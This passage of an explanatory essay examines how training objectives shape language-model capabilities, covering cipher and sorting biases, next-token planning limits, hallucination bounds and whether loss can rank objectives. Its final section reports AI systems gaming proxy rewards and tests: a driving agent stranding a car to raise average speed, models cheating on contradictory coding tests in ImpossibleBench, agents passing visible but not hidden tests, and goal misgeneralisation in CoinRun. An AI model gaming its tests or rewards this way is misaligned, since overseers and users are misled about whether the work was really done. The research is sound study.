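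janus, the blogger whose translation experiment nost had cited, replied that gradual improvement in single steps can produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 3 times in 100,000. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will succeed 90% of the time. nost granted that this might explain an abrupt improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic, but observed that writing a long passage also takes many steps and had improved smoothly. In a later note, nost acknowledged early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some tasks improved smoothly and others jumped at around 100 billion parameters. So the shape of the loss doesn't rule out sudden gains in ability.

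### A forecast from 2021

nost predicted that larger language models would be highly useful but "banal". They wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and little would come of their abstract reasoning.

Mathematics has since been a severe test of that forecast. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and had solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The revision means the two scores may not come from exactly the same problems, but the change is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

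nost's forecast was badly wrong about AI systems. It is harder to say whether it was wrong about prediction alone, because developers didn't just make GPT-3 larger but also used reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution whether or not a person would have written it. An enthusiast could say that pretraining had already supplied the necessary abilities. nost could answer that the later training created them, and the 2021 post did allow that language models might one day become parts of a more general system. To settle this, researchers would need to test how well a base model of the same size, trained on the same text, could do on the same problems with the best available elicitation.

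The scores do count against the sceptic who thinks that a system which began by predicting words can never reason.

### Weaknesses that the objective predicts

A training objective may be a better guide to which tasks will be hard for a model than to the upper limit of its abilities. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrowed this idea from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. By the same reasoning, language models should show traces of having learned to predict web text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

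One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. There is only one correct answer, however strange it may be. But by Bayes' rule, the best prediction depends both on how well an answer fits the input and on how likely that answer is in general:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

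If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second would make no difference. But suppose a model has learned it imperfectly, and the message ends with "a bridge of their owl". Going by the coded letters alone, the model might calculate that "owl" is 18 times as likely as "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as common in that position, the model will still give "own" about 56 times the probability of "owl". GPT-4 wrote "own" when McCoy and colleagues gave it this sentence.

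They compared likely answers with unlikely ones, and common tasks with rare ones. Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | Natural sentence: 51% | Scrambled words: 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | Natural sentence: 97% | Scrambled words: 53% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
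| Sort numbers | Ascending order: 82% | Descending order: 80% |

In web text, references to alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as references to reverse alphabetical order, while references to ascending and descending order are about equally common. On sorting tasks, GPT-4's performance differed greatly between the two directions only for alphabetical sorting, where the frequencies also differed greatly.

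GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the shift. It decoded 82% of natural sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The difficulty of the cipher can't explain this difference. A shift of 1 is the standard textbook example, and a shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it. When GPT-4 failed to decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead. With a shift of 10, it turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

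McCoy and colleagues also asked models to count lists of 1 to 100 words or characters. GPT-4's accuracy depended more on how common the correct number was in web text than on how large it was. For words, the rank correlations were 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. In one pair of examples, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. This lets them use simple prompts, as long as they treat both conditions the same way. It's unclear how many of these effects come from the objective itself. A model trained on the same text with a different objective would have had just as little practice with a cipher that shifts letters by 2. The preference for likely answers is easier to attribute to prediction, since it appears even when the cipher stays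 the same.

A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. When asked to form a word from the second letter of each word in a list, o1 was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. These results fit a system shaped by both kinds of training, although OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained o1. Inferring a finished system's weaknesses from one stage of its training is therefore risky, because a later stage may remove some and leave others.

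Newer work still reports related problems. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which models take a shortcut to a wrong conclusion even though their answers to separate questions show that they have the relevant facts.

### Next-token training and planning

Some researchers trace poor planning to next-token prediction itself. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, attributes many core weaknesses of language models to this objective. One common argument is that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

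Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this argument is about how a model writes out its answer. The model may still have learned a good plan, and software that checks for errors and backtracks might recover it. They looked instead for a case where the training itself fails.

In one path-finding task, several paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between points, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path that connects them. This is easy to do by working backwards from the goal, because there is only one way back. During training, however, the model predicts each point given the correct earlier points, so it can find most of them by looking up a single link. Only the choice of path at the start requires looking ahead, and that choice is a single token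 in each example.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, with two different architectures, on 200,000 examples. Even models that fitted the training data perfectly did no better than chance on new graphs of the same shape, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, most models followed that path to its end almost every time, as one would expect if the models had learned only to look up the next link.

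The same architectures learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards. On some easier graphs, models also learned to write it forwards if the researchers hid the correct earlier points during training and made the models predict the whole path from the graph alone. So the architectures could represent a solution, but the usual training had failed to find it. The objective alone can't explain this failure, because the models that wrote the path backwards were also trained by next-token prediction.

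In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got small models to learn the forward version too. One method kept ordinary next-token training but randomly hid or replaced some of the earlier points. A model then has to practise following several links at a time, which is part of what it needs to choose the right path. This result undermines the claim that next-token training can't teach even this simple form of planning, but the models still struggled as the graphs grew, so it doesn't show that such training is good at planning.

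Other objectives may teach planning better. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed simple tasks that resemble creative work, such as finding new connections in a network of facts. Methods that predict several tokens together produced more diverse and original answers than next-token training. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that multi-token prediction also did better at finding paths, at logic problems and at Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. They proved that, for a simplified two-layer network on a star-shaped graph, multi-token prediction leads the model to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backwards. Developers have already adopted multi-token prediction in large models such as DeepSeek-V3, according to *Predicting the Order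 of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025). These results give developers a reason to consider a different objective, but they don't show that models trained on next tokens can't plan.

### A limit with a proof

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive one limit from the pretraining objective mathematically. They start with a simpler problem, in which a classifier has to tell valid statements from plausible errors. Any base model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues test it on a mixture that is half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

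$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is how often the model generates errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often it misclassifies statements in the mixture. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is only 1/364. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small too. If a model misclassifies 10% of the statements, it should then generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

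"Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, will be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

The proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. A model can still avoid factual errors by always saying "I don't know", although this makes it a terrible model of text. Later training could teach a model to say this only when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations persist partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on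 average by guessing and none by abstaining, so developers who optimise for these scores encourage it to guess.

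## Whether capability scores can rank training objectives

Next-token prediction may encourage false statements and a bias towards likely answers, yet still produce more capable systems than any other objective. To compare it with another objective, a researcher could train one model on each and give both the same test. If one model scored higher, the researcher might conclude that its objective was better.

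As with the engineer's chemistry test, that conclusion holds only if both models have the same size, amount of training data and computing power. The researcher also has to match:

- the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data;
- the architecture;
- the optimiser settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights;
- the effort that goes into elicitation.

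Small models often score no better than chance on capability tests, so researchers commonly compare their losses instead. This works only if a lower loss reliably means a more capable model.

### Where loss and capability move together

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different moments in its training. Some were transformers, the usual architecture for language models. Others were Mamba models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back over all of it. For each checkpoint, the researchers plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. With a fixed training setup, the points lay close to a curve of the form

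$$L_{\text{answers}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{answers}}$$

Here the two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the curve's shape. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time and trained again from scratch. Changing the architecture, model size, context length or learning rate barely moved the curve, but changing the training data moved it a long way. Their results for models with about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion tokens of training, give a sense of the sizes involved:

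| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama (a transformer) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (a mixture of sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

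On the same data, the two architectures differ by at most 0.16 in their loss on correct answers, while changing the data changes that loss by up to 0.87. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do much worse on the answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, so general loss would have been a poor basis for choosing between these datasets.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this regularity the "perplexity-capability correspondence" in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They write that models with the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss) have the same capabilities, as long as the pretraining data stays fixed.

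*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, July 2026) supports the correspondence with actual test scores. It compares ways to get more out of a limited supply of text, because developers are running short of good new text. Some of the models saw each document once, some saw it many times, and some also saw paraphrases by a small language model. The models had between 14 million and 600 million parameters. When Qin and colleagues plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on unseen text, the runs from every strategy and model size fell on a single curve. They found the same for the loss on correct answers to harder tests, including mathematics and programming. Paraphrasing changes the wording of the data, so the correspondence holds despite some variation in the data. But all the text came from one corpus, and a different corpus might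 well have produced a different curve.

A model's loss on correct answers can fall without its score rising. One of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' Mamba models followed its curve closely on a set of hard science questions without ever beating chance. A more important limit for ranking objectives is that the models in both studies learned by standard methods. Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose to use only standard loss functions, and they acknowledge that a new way of training could shift the curve. The correspondence therefore helps a developer compare two architectures trained on the same text with the same objective, but it gives much less reason to trust a comparison between objectives.

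### Equal loss, unequal capability

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) was the main early challenge to relying on loss. It found that models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks, and attributed this to implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Its theory linked better results to flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The experiments used simplified datasets, so it remained unclear how much the effect mattered for ordinary language models.

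*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases in more realistic models. Weight decay is an optimiser setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and developers usually set it to 0.1. Han and colleagues trained five groups of models, with up to 4 billion parameters. The models within a group differed only in their weight decay. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, six of which required step-by-step reasoning.

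In one group of models, which had 1 billion parameters and saw 140 tokens per parameter, the loss after pretraining was 2.6088 with the default weight decay, 2.6208 with a weight decay of 0.3, and 2.7064 with a weight decay of 1.0. A developer choosing by loss would keep the default, but after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, both of the other models did noticeably better, and the one with a weight decay of 0.3 did best. The model with a weight decay of 1.0 beat the default even though, after pretraining, it gave the true tokens about 9% less probability on (geometric) average than the default did.

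Han and colleagues found at least one reversal like this in three of the five groups. No group had more than ten models, which is too few to show how common reversals are. Overall, lower loss still tended to go with better results. They suggest that stronger weight decay makes a model easier to adapt, partly because the model organises information more accessibly. In support of this, a simple linear classifier could read the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the internal activations of models trained with more weight decay. They also warn that, for very large models trained for very long, the benefit of lower loss may outweigh the gain in adaptability.

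A lower loss also may not mean a more capable model when the two models being compared differ in shape. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 512 narrow layers and the other with 128 wide ones. The wide model reached a lower training loss, but the two practically tied across 14 benchmarks, averaging 52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one. The deep model scored higher on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems (38.1 against 35.3), while the wide model did better on several tests of everyday knowledge and passage completion. With only one training run of each, a gap of two or three points on a single benchmark could be partly luck, so it is safer to conclude that the wide model's lower loss brought no overall advantage.

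This comparison also shows how much optimiser settings matter. Chen and Wei used a learning rate of 0.006 for the deep model and 0.003 for the wide one. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the deep model averages only 49.4 with a learning rate of 0.003. If they had used 0.003 for both, the wide model would have won by almost three points, and width would have seemed better.

The sharpest mismatch between loss and capability comes from chemistry. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of symbols, so a model can learn from molecules much as it learns from text. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden symbols in these strings, then tested them on 36 tasks that involve predicting a molecule's properties. In one experiment they kept the model and the data the same and compared 17 checkpoints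 from four passes through the data. The loss fell throughout, but performance after fine-tuning levelled off early. When they instead froze each checkpoint and trained only a linear layer on top of it, checkpoints with a lower loss tended to do worse on 26 of the 36 tasks.

Sagawa and Kojima found a clearer relationship when they compared models of different sizes. Larger models had lower losses and usually did better on the tasks. So a fall in loss can mean different things depending on whether it comes from a larger model or longer training. They also tested a measure of flatness, following Liu and colleagues, but it didn't reliably predict performance either.

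### How both sets of findings can be true

Differences between the studies explain some of the conflict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried weight decays of 0.033 and 0.1 and saw no effect on their curves, but the surprising results of Han and colleagues involve higher values. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested their models without any further training. A model's loss may be a good guide to what it can do immediately but less useful for predicting how well it will learn something else.

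Loss is also a better guide to large differences in ability than to small ones. It predicts ability well along a curve that runs from barely trained models to fully trained ones. But two good candidates sit close together on that curve, where the scatter around it can be larger than the difference in their loss. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results on FineWeb-Edu, for example, the Llama model has a slightly lower loss on general text than the Mamba model but a slightly higher loss on the correct answers.

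Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Capability Salience Vector*: the average loss weights every token equally. Suppose that a mathematical argument could go wrong at only 1% of the tokens in a text. A model that doubles its probability on those tokens lowers its average loss by $0.01 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.007$. A second model that instead raises its probability on each of the remaining tokens by a factor of 1.01 lowers its average loss by about 0.010. The second model's loss falls further, although it has learned no mathematics.

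Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same architecture and the same sources of text, but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal computing power, the two series got different scores on some benchmarks. The researchers also compared more than 50 public models and found that some with the same loss had different scores. They then learned a separate weight for each token in a small validation set, so that tokens relevant to a capability counted for more. The weighted loss predicted benchmark scores with a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical miss of about three percentage points. This supports their explanation that some tokens matter more than others to a given capability, although the method needs scores from other models to learn the weights.

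Loss is a useful proxy for capability when the data and objective are fixed and the differences between models are large. It is less suited to comparing training objectives, because the objective then varies and the differences are often small.

### An objective that wins and loses

Comparing test scores directly avoids the problems with loss, but it doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The clearest evidence comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, who compared objectives for fine-tuning. The current version of the study covers 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, they consider losses of the form

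$$f^{\alpha}(p) = \frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the usual log loss, $-\ln p$. With $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, the chance that a token sampled from the model is wrong.

Log loss and $1-p$ are both lowest when the model gives the correct token a probability of $p = 1$, but they differ in how strongly training raises that token's score. The strength is proportional to $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is 0 for log loss and 1 for $1-p$. When $p = 0.01$, this expression equals 0.99 under log loss and 0.0099 under $1-p$, so the push is 100 times as strong under log loss. When $p = 0.5$, it is only twice as strong. Training with log loss therefore depends heavily on correct tokens that the model considers unlikely, which have little effect under $1-p$.

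It depends on the model whether ignoring them is wise. If a model already knows a lot of mathematics, a surprising token in a worked solution may well be a mistake or an arbitrary choice of words. If it knows nothing about a task, every correct token is surprising and there is nothing else to learn from. Li and colleagues measured how familiar a task was by the average probability that a model gave to the correct tokens before fine-tuning. This was around 0.8 for mathematics, 0.5 for medical questions and 0.01 for puzzles about words drawn as large letters made of keyboard characters. Some of the scores after fine-tuning were:

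| Task | Base model | Log loss | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medical questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Drawn-letter puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Drawn-letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues could have reported that $1-p$ was far superior if they had studied only mathematics, where it nearly doubled one model's score, or that it was useless if they had studied only the puzzles. Even with the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, $1-p$ wins in one domain, nearly ties in another, and loses in a third.

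The ranking can also change with model size, even when the task stays the same. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 to follow instructions, using the same data and evaluation. Log loss did better with the 3-billion-parameter model, and $1-p$ did better with the 14-billion-parameter one. A developer who compared the objectives only on the smaller model would have chosen the worse one for the larger model.

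Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the reversal. In a simplified setting, they prove that $1-p$ initially reduces errors at least as fast as log loss if the model already puts most of its probability on the right tokens, and that log loss is at least as fast if the model's predictions are uniform. The proof covers only the very start of training, so the evidence for which objective ends up ahead has to come from the experiments.

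One of their checks casts some doubt on whether the objective itself is responsible. They kept log loss but ignored every token the model gave a probability below 0.2. On mathematics, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 17.0 to 32.0, almost all of the gain from switching to $1-p$. Ignoring those tokens in effect removes some of the training data, so $1-p$ may work well on mathematics mainly because it filters out bad examples. If so, better data might make the switch unnecessary.

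It is also unclear what counts as a strong starting model. Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 0.9 on the mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning, yet Li and colleagues put it at the strong end because it gave the training solutions a high probability. They acknowledge that predicted probability doesn't always match true capability. They advise measuring this probability before choosing an objective, which seems sensible, but a developer would still have to test the choice.

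### Why the losses themselves can't settle it

The losses reached under different objectives don't show which objective produced the better model, because they are in different units. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 under log loss, 0.50 under $1-p$ and about 0.10 with $\alpha = 10$.

Scoring both models with the same formula puts their scores in the same units, but the ranking can depend on which formula is chosen. Suppose a text has two tokens. Model A gives each a probability of 0.5, while model B gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.10. Model A has the better average log loss (0.69 against 1.16), but model B has the better average of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability given to each token (0.455 against 0.500). Each formula tends to favour the kind of model that training on it would produce.

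Other objectives involve different prediction tasks. Sagawa and Kojima's models use the symbols on both sides of a gap, while a next-token model uses only what came before. A model that predicts several tokens at once has to predict further ahead, which is harder, so its total loss may be high even if it has learned more. Comparing these models requires a measure independent of their objectives, such as how many problems each one solves.

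### Two objectives changing places

Even a measure outside the objectives can produce unstable results. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on worked chemistry solutions. Most of the problems are of a familiar kind, but some use the company's own notation, which the model has never seen. The solutions contain some mistakes.

The company tries both log loss and $1-p$. With log loss, the model learns the notation but also picks up some of the mistakes, and it ends up solving 60% of the familiar problems and 50% of those in the new notation. With $1-p$, it ignores most of the mistakes and never learns the notation, so it solves 75% of the familiar problems and none of the others. The company then corrects the solutions and trains again. The model trained with log loss now solves 70% of the familiar problems, and the other results stay the same. On tests of 100 problems, the scores would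 be:

| Training solutions | Test problems | Log loss | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mistakes | 80 familiar, 20 in new notation | 58 | 60 |
| With mistakes | 60 familiar, 40 in new notation | 56 | 45 |
| Corrected | 80 familiar, 20 in new notation | 66 | 60 |

With the original data and the first test, $1-p$ scores higher than log loss, but changing either the test or the data reverses the ranking. With the uncorrected solutions, log loss scores higher once more than about 23 of the 100 problems use the new notation. Whoever chooses the mix of problems therefore also determines which objective ranks higher, perhaps without realising it. The separate scores for the two kinds of problem are more informative than any of the totals, because the company can weight them to match its own work.

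### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair comparison uses the same data and architecture for both objectives, but using the same optimiser settings may favour whichever objective they suit, as it would have favoured Chen and Wei's wide model. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each objective. The researcher should then choose the settings that perform best on a separate set of problems, measured after any fine-tuning the finished system will receive, because Han and colleagues' results show that the settings with the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best.

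Researchers have to try many combinations of settings if the models are small. Lourie and colleagues tried to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss of larger models from that of smaller ones. The fit was unreliable with 4 or 16 combinations at each size and accurate only with 256. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Four random attempts would therefore find a combination that good about 28% of the time for the smaller models and 73% of the time for the larger ones. If a researcher tries only a few combinations with each objective, one objective may score higher just by luck.

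A comparison of training objectives may not be able to hold both data and computing power equal. If one objective takes twice as much computation per token as another, two models trained on the same text will have used different amounts of computing power. Qin and colleagues distinguish between training runs that more computation would improve and runs that only new text would improve. A developer who is short of text should compare objectives on equal data, and one who is short of chips should compare them on equal computing power. The two comparisons could rank the objectives differently, so any report of the result should state which resource was held equal.

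The researcher then needs to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, with more than one kind of data and several random starting points. The researcher should put equal effort into eliciting each model's capabilities, give every model the same tests, and report results for each kind of task with an estimate of the uncertainty. If one objective scores best in nearly every comparison, the researcher can recommend it with some confidence for similar models and tasks. If the best objective varies, as it did for Li and colleagues, it is more useful to describe when each one works.

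Few researchers can afford to do all of this. Qin and colleagues used more than 250,000 H100 GPU-hours to study two ways of getting more training out of a single corpus, even though their largest model had only 600 million parameters.

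## Whether capability shows which goal a model has learned

Comparing training objectives shows how capable a system each one produces, but not whether the system pursues what its designers wanted. The objective may reward the wrong thing, as with the checker that gave full marks to an answer endorsing a conspiracy theory because it contained a required phrase. Or the objective may reward the right thing throughout training while the system learns a different goal that earns the same reward. In both cases, the system may be very good at what it does.

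### Rewards that miss the point

Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward. Pan and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to the mismatch between the proxy and true rewards, called reward or goal misspecification, as agents become more capable. In one simulation, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop short of the highway and stay there, because a merging car slows down all the others.

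When the proxy is average speed, stranding one driver can improve the score. For example, if nine cars travel at 30 metres per second while a tenth stands still, waiting to merge, the average is 27. If the tenth car merges and everyone slows to 25, the average drops to 25.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarizes work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward, with true reward dropping sharply past a certain level of capability. Because finding the exploit took skill, the high proxy scores were good evidence of skill but no evidence that the agents did what the designers wanted.

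Later results on language models are more mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated 54.0% of the time on one set of tasks. But the newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

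*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend. It shows coding agents one set of tests, then scores their software on a hidden set as well. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank as capability rose, though it remained even for the strongest models.

The two benchmarks probably give different results because only SpecBench can be passed honestly. On SpecBench, a strong model can pass the visible tests by building the software properly, so it has less need of shortcuts than a weak one. On ImpossibleBench, a model can pass only by cheating, so the results depend on both its willingness to cheat and its skill at cheating, and a weak model may look honest because it can't find the trick. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the risks of reward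 hacking grow directly with capability. That seems too simple for these results, although it may hold where the exploit is harder to find than the honest solution, as on Pan and colleagues' highway.

Training on the proxy can also widen the gap between a model's proxy score and its score on the intended goal, even when the model is already competent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converts small grid-world puzzles into text. The agent sees one reward, while the researchers also score it on a hidden safety objective. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap in models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, because the models settled early on strategies that earned high reward and never found the safer ones. Some behaviour that looked safe came from the models misunderstanding the puzzle.

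### Right reward, wrong goal

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from Langosco and colleagues (2022), who used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent earns its reward for collecting the coin, which is what the designers want, but during training the coin is always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

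The agent kept its skill after the change but used it to reach the wrong place. If it had started falling into pits, the natural explanation would have been that it lacked skill in unfamiliar levels. To distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, a researcher has to score the same behaviour against both the intended goal and the rival goal. Low scores on both suggest incompetence, while a low score on the intended goal and a high score on the rival suggest that the agent learned the rival.

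In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used this double scoring and worked out when the problem can arise. In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". They call a level "distinguishing" if the best way to pursue the proxy goal scores badly on the true goal. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing.

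Suppose that 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing and that reaching the cheese is worth 1. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 1.00 on average, and one that always goes to the corner scores 0.99. Real training stops somewhere near the best possible score, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of that score, it may produce either mouse. If 95% of mazes were then distinguishing, the first mouse would still score 1.00, but the second would score 0.05. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if distinguishing levels are rarer than the margin by which training may miss the optimum, training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal. The theorem establishes that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

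They also prove that a different objective rules it out. The regret of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) in a level $\theta$ is the amount by which it falls short of the best score anyone could get there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the average score by the true goal. Training now minimises regret against an adversary that picks the worst mazes for the current mouse, instead of maximising the average over a fixed set of mazes. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret everywhere. If training gets within 0.02 of that, the trained mouse's regret is at most 0.02 in every maze the adversary could choose. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever it ignores reachable cheese, so training that gets this close can't end with that mouse.

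Ordinary training on the corner maze failed to generalise correctly until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while the regret-based methods already succeeded at 1%. When given the exact best score for each level, the most flexible adversary did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Without those scores, it has to estimate them from what agents have achieved so far. In a harder game about collecting keys and opening chests, the estimates were misleading, and ordinary training did better.

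Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to fix the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the threshold varies between games, so no single percentage applies to all of them. Their method has the advantage that the designer doesn't have to guess the proxy goal in advance, but training must be able to reach levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and the reward must be correct on those levels. A game designer can arrange both conditions, but a company training an assistant to answer questions that nobody can check may not be able to arrange either.

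### One behaviour, three explanations

A more radical argument holds that goals can remain uncertain even after someone has watched the system in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each outcome, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Take an agent that always collects a coin when it could have left it. At least three combinations fit:

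| Explanation | Reward for collecting | Reward for leaving | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent with reward $R$ | 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward |
| Anti-rational agent with reward $-R$ | −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward |
| Agent with no reward | 0 | 0 | Always collect |

In CoinRun, researchers could separate two goals by moving the coin. A similar test doesn't help here, because the same construction works for any behaviour, however complicated. Minimising the negative of a reward produces the same behaviour as maximising the reward, and a fixed rule can list what the agent does in each situation, whatever goal we assign to it.

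Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify the goal. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a planner that just follows the fixed rule contains little else. The mirror image of the sensible explanation adds only the two minus signs. So the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, and may be simpler.

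The three explanations give identical predictions, so someone who only wants to predict the agent doesn't need to choose between them. But the choice matters to someone who wants to change the agent or serve its wishes. For instance, an assistant that learns what people want by watching them has to decide whether a person who keeps losing at chess wants to lose.

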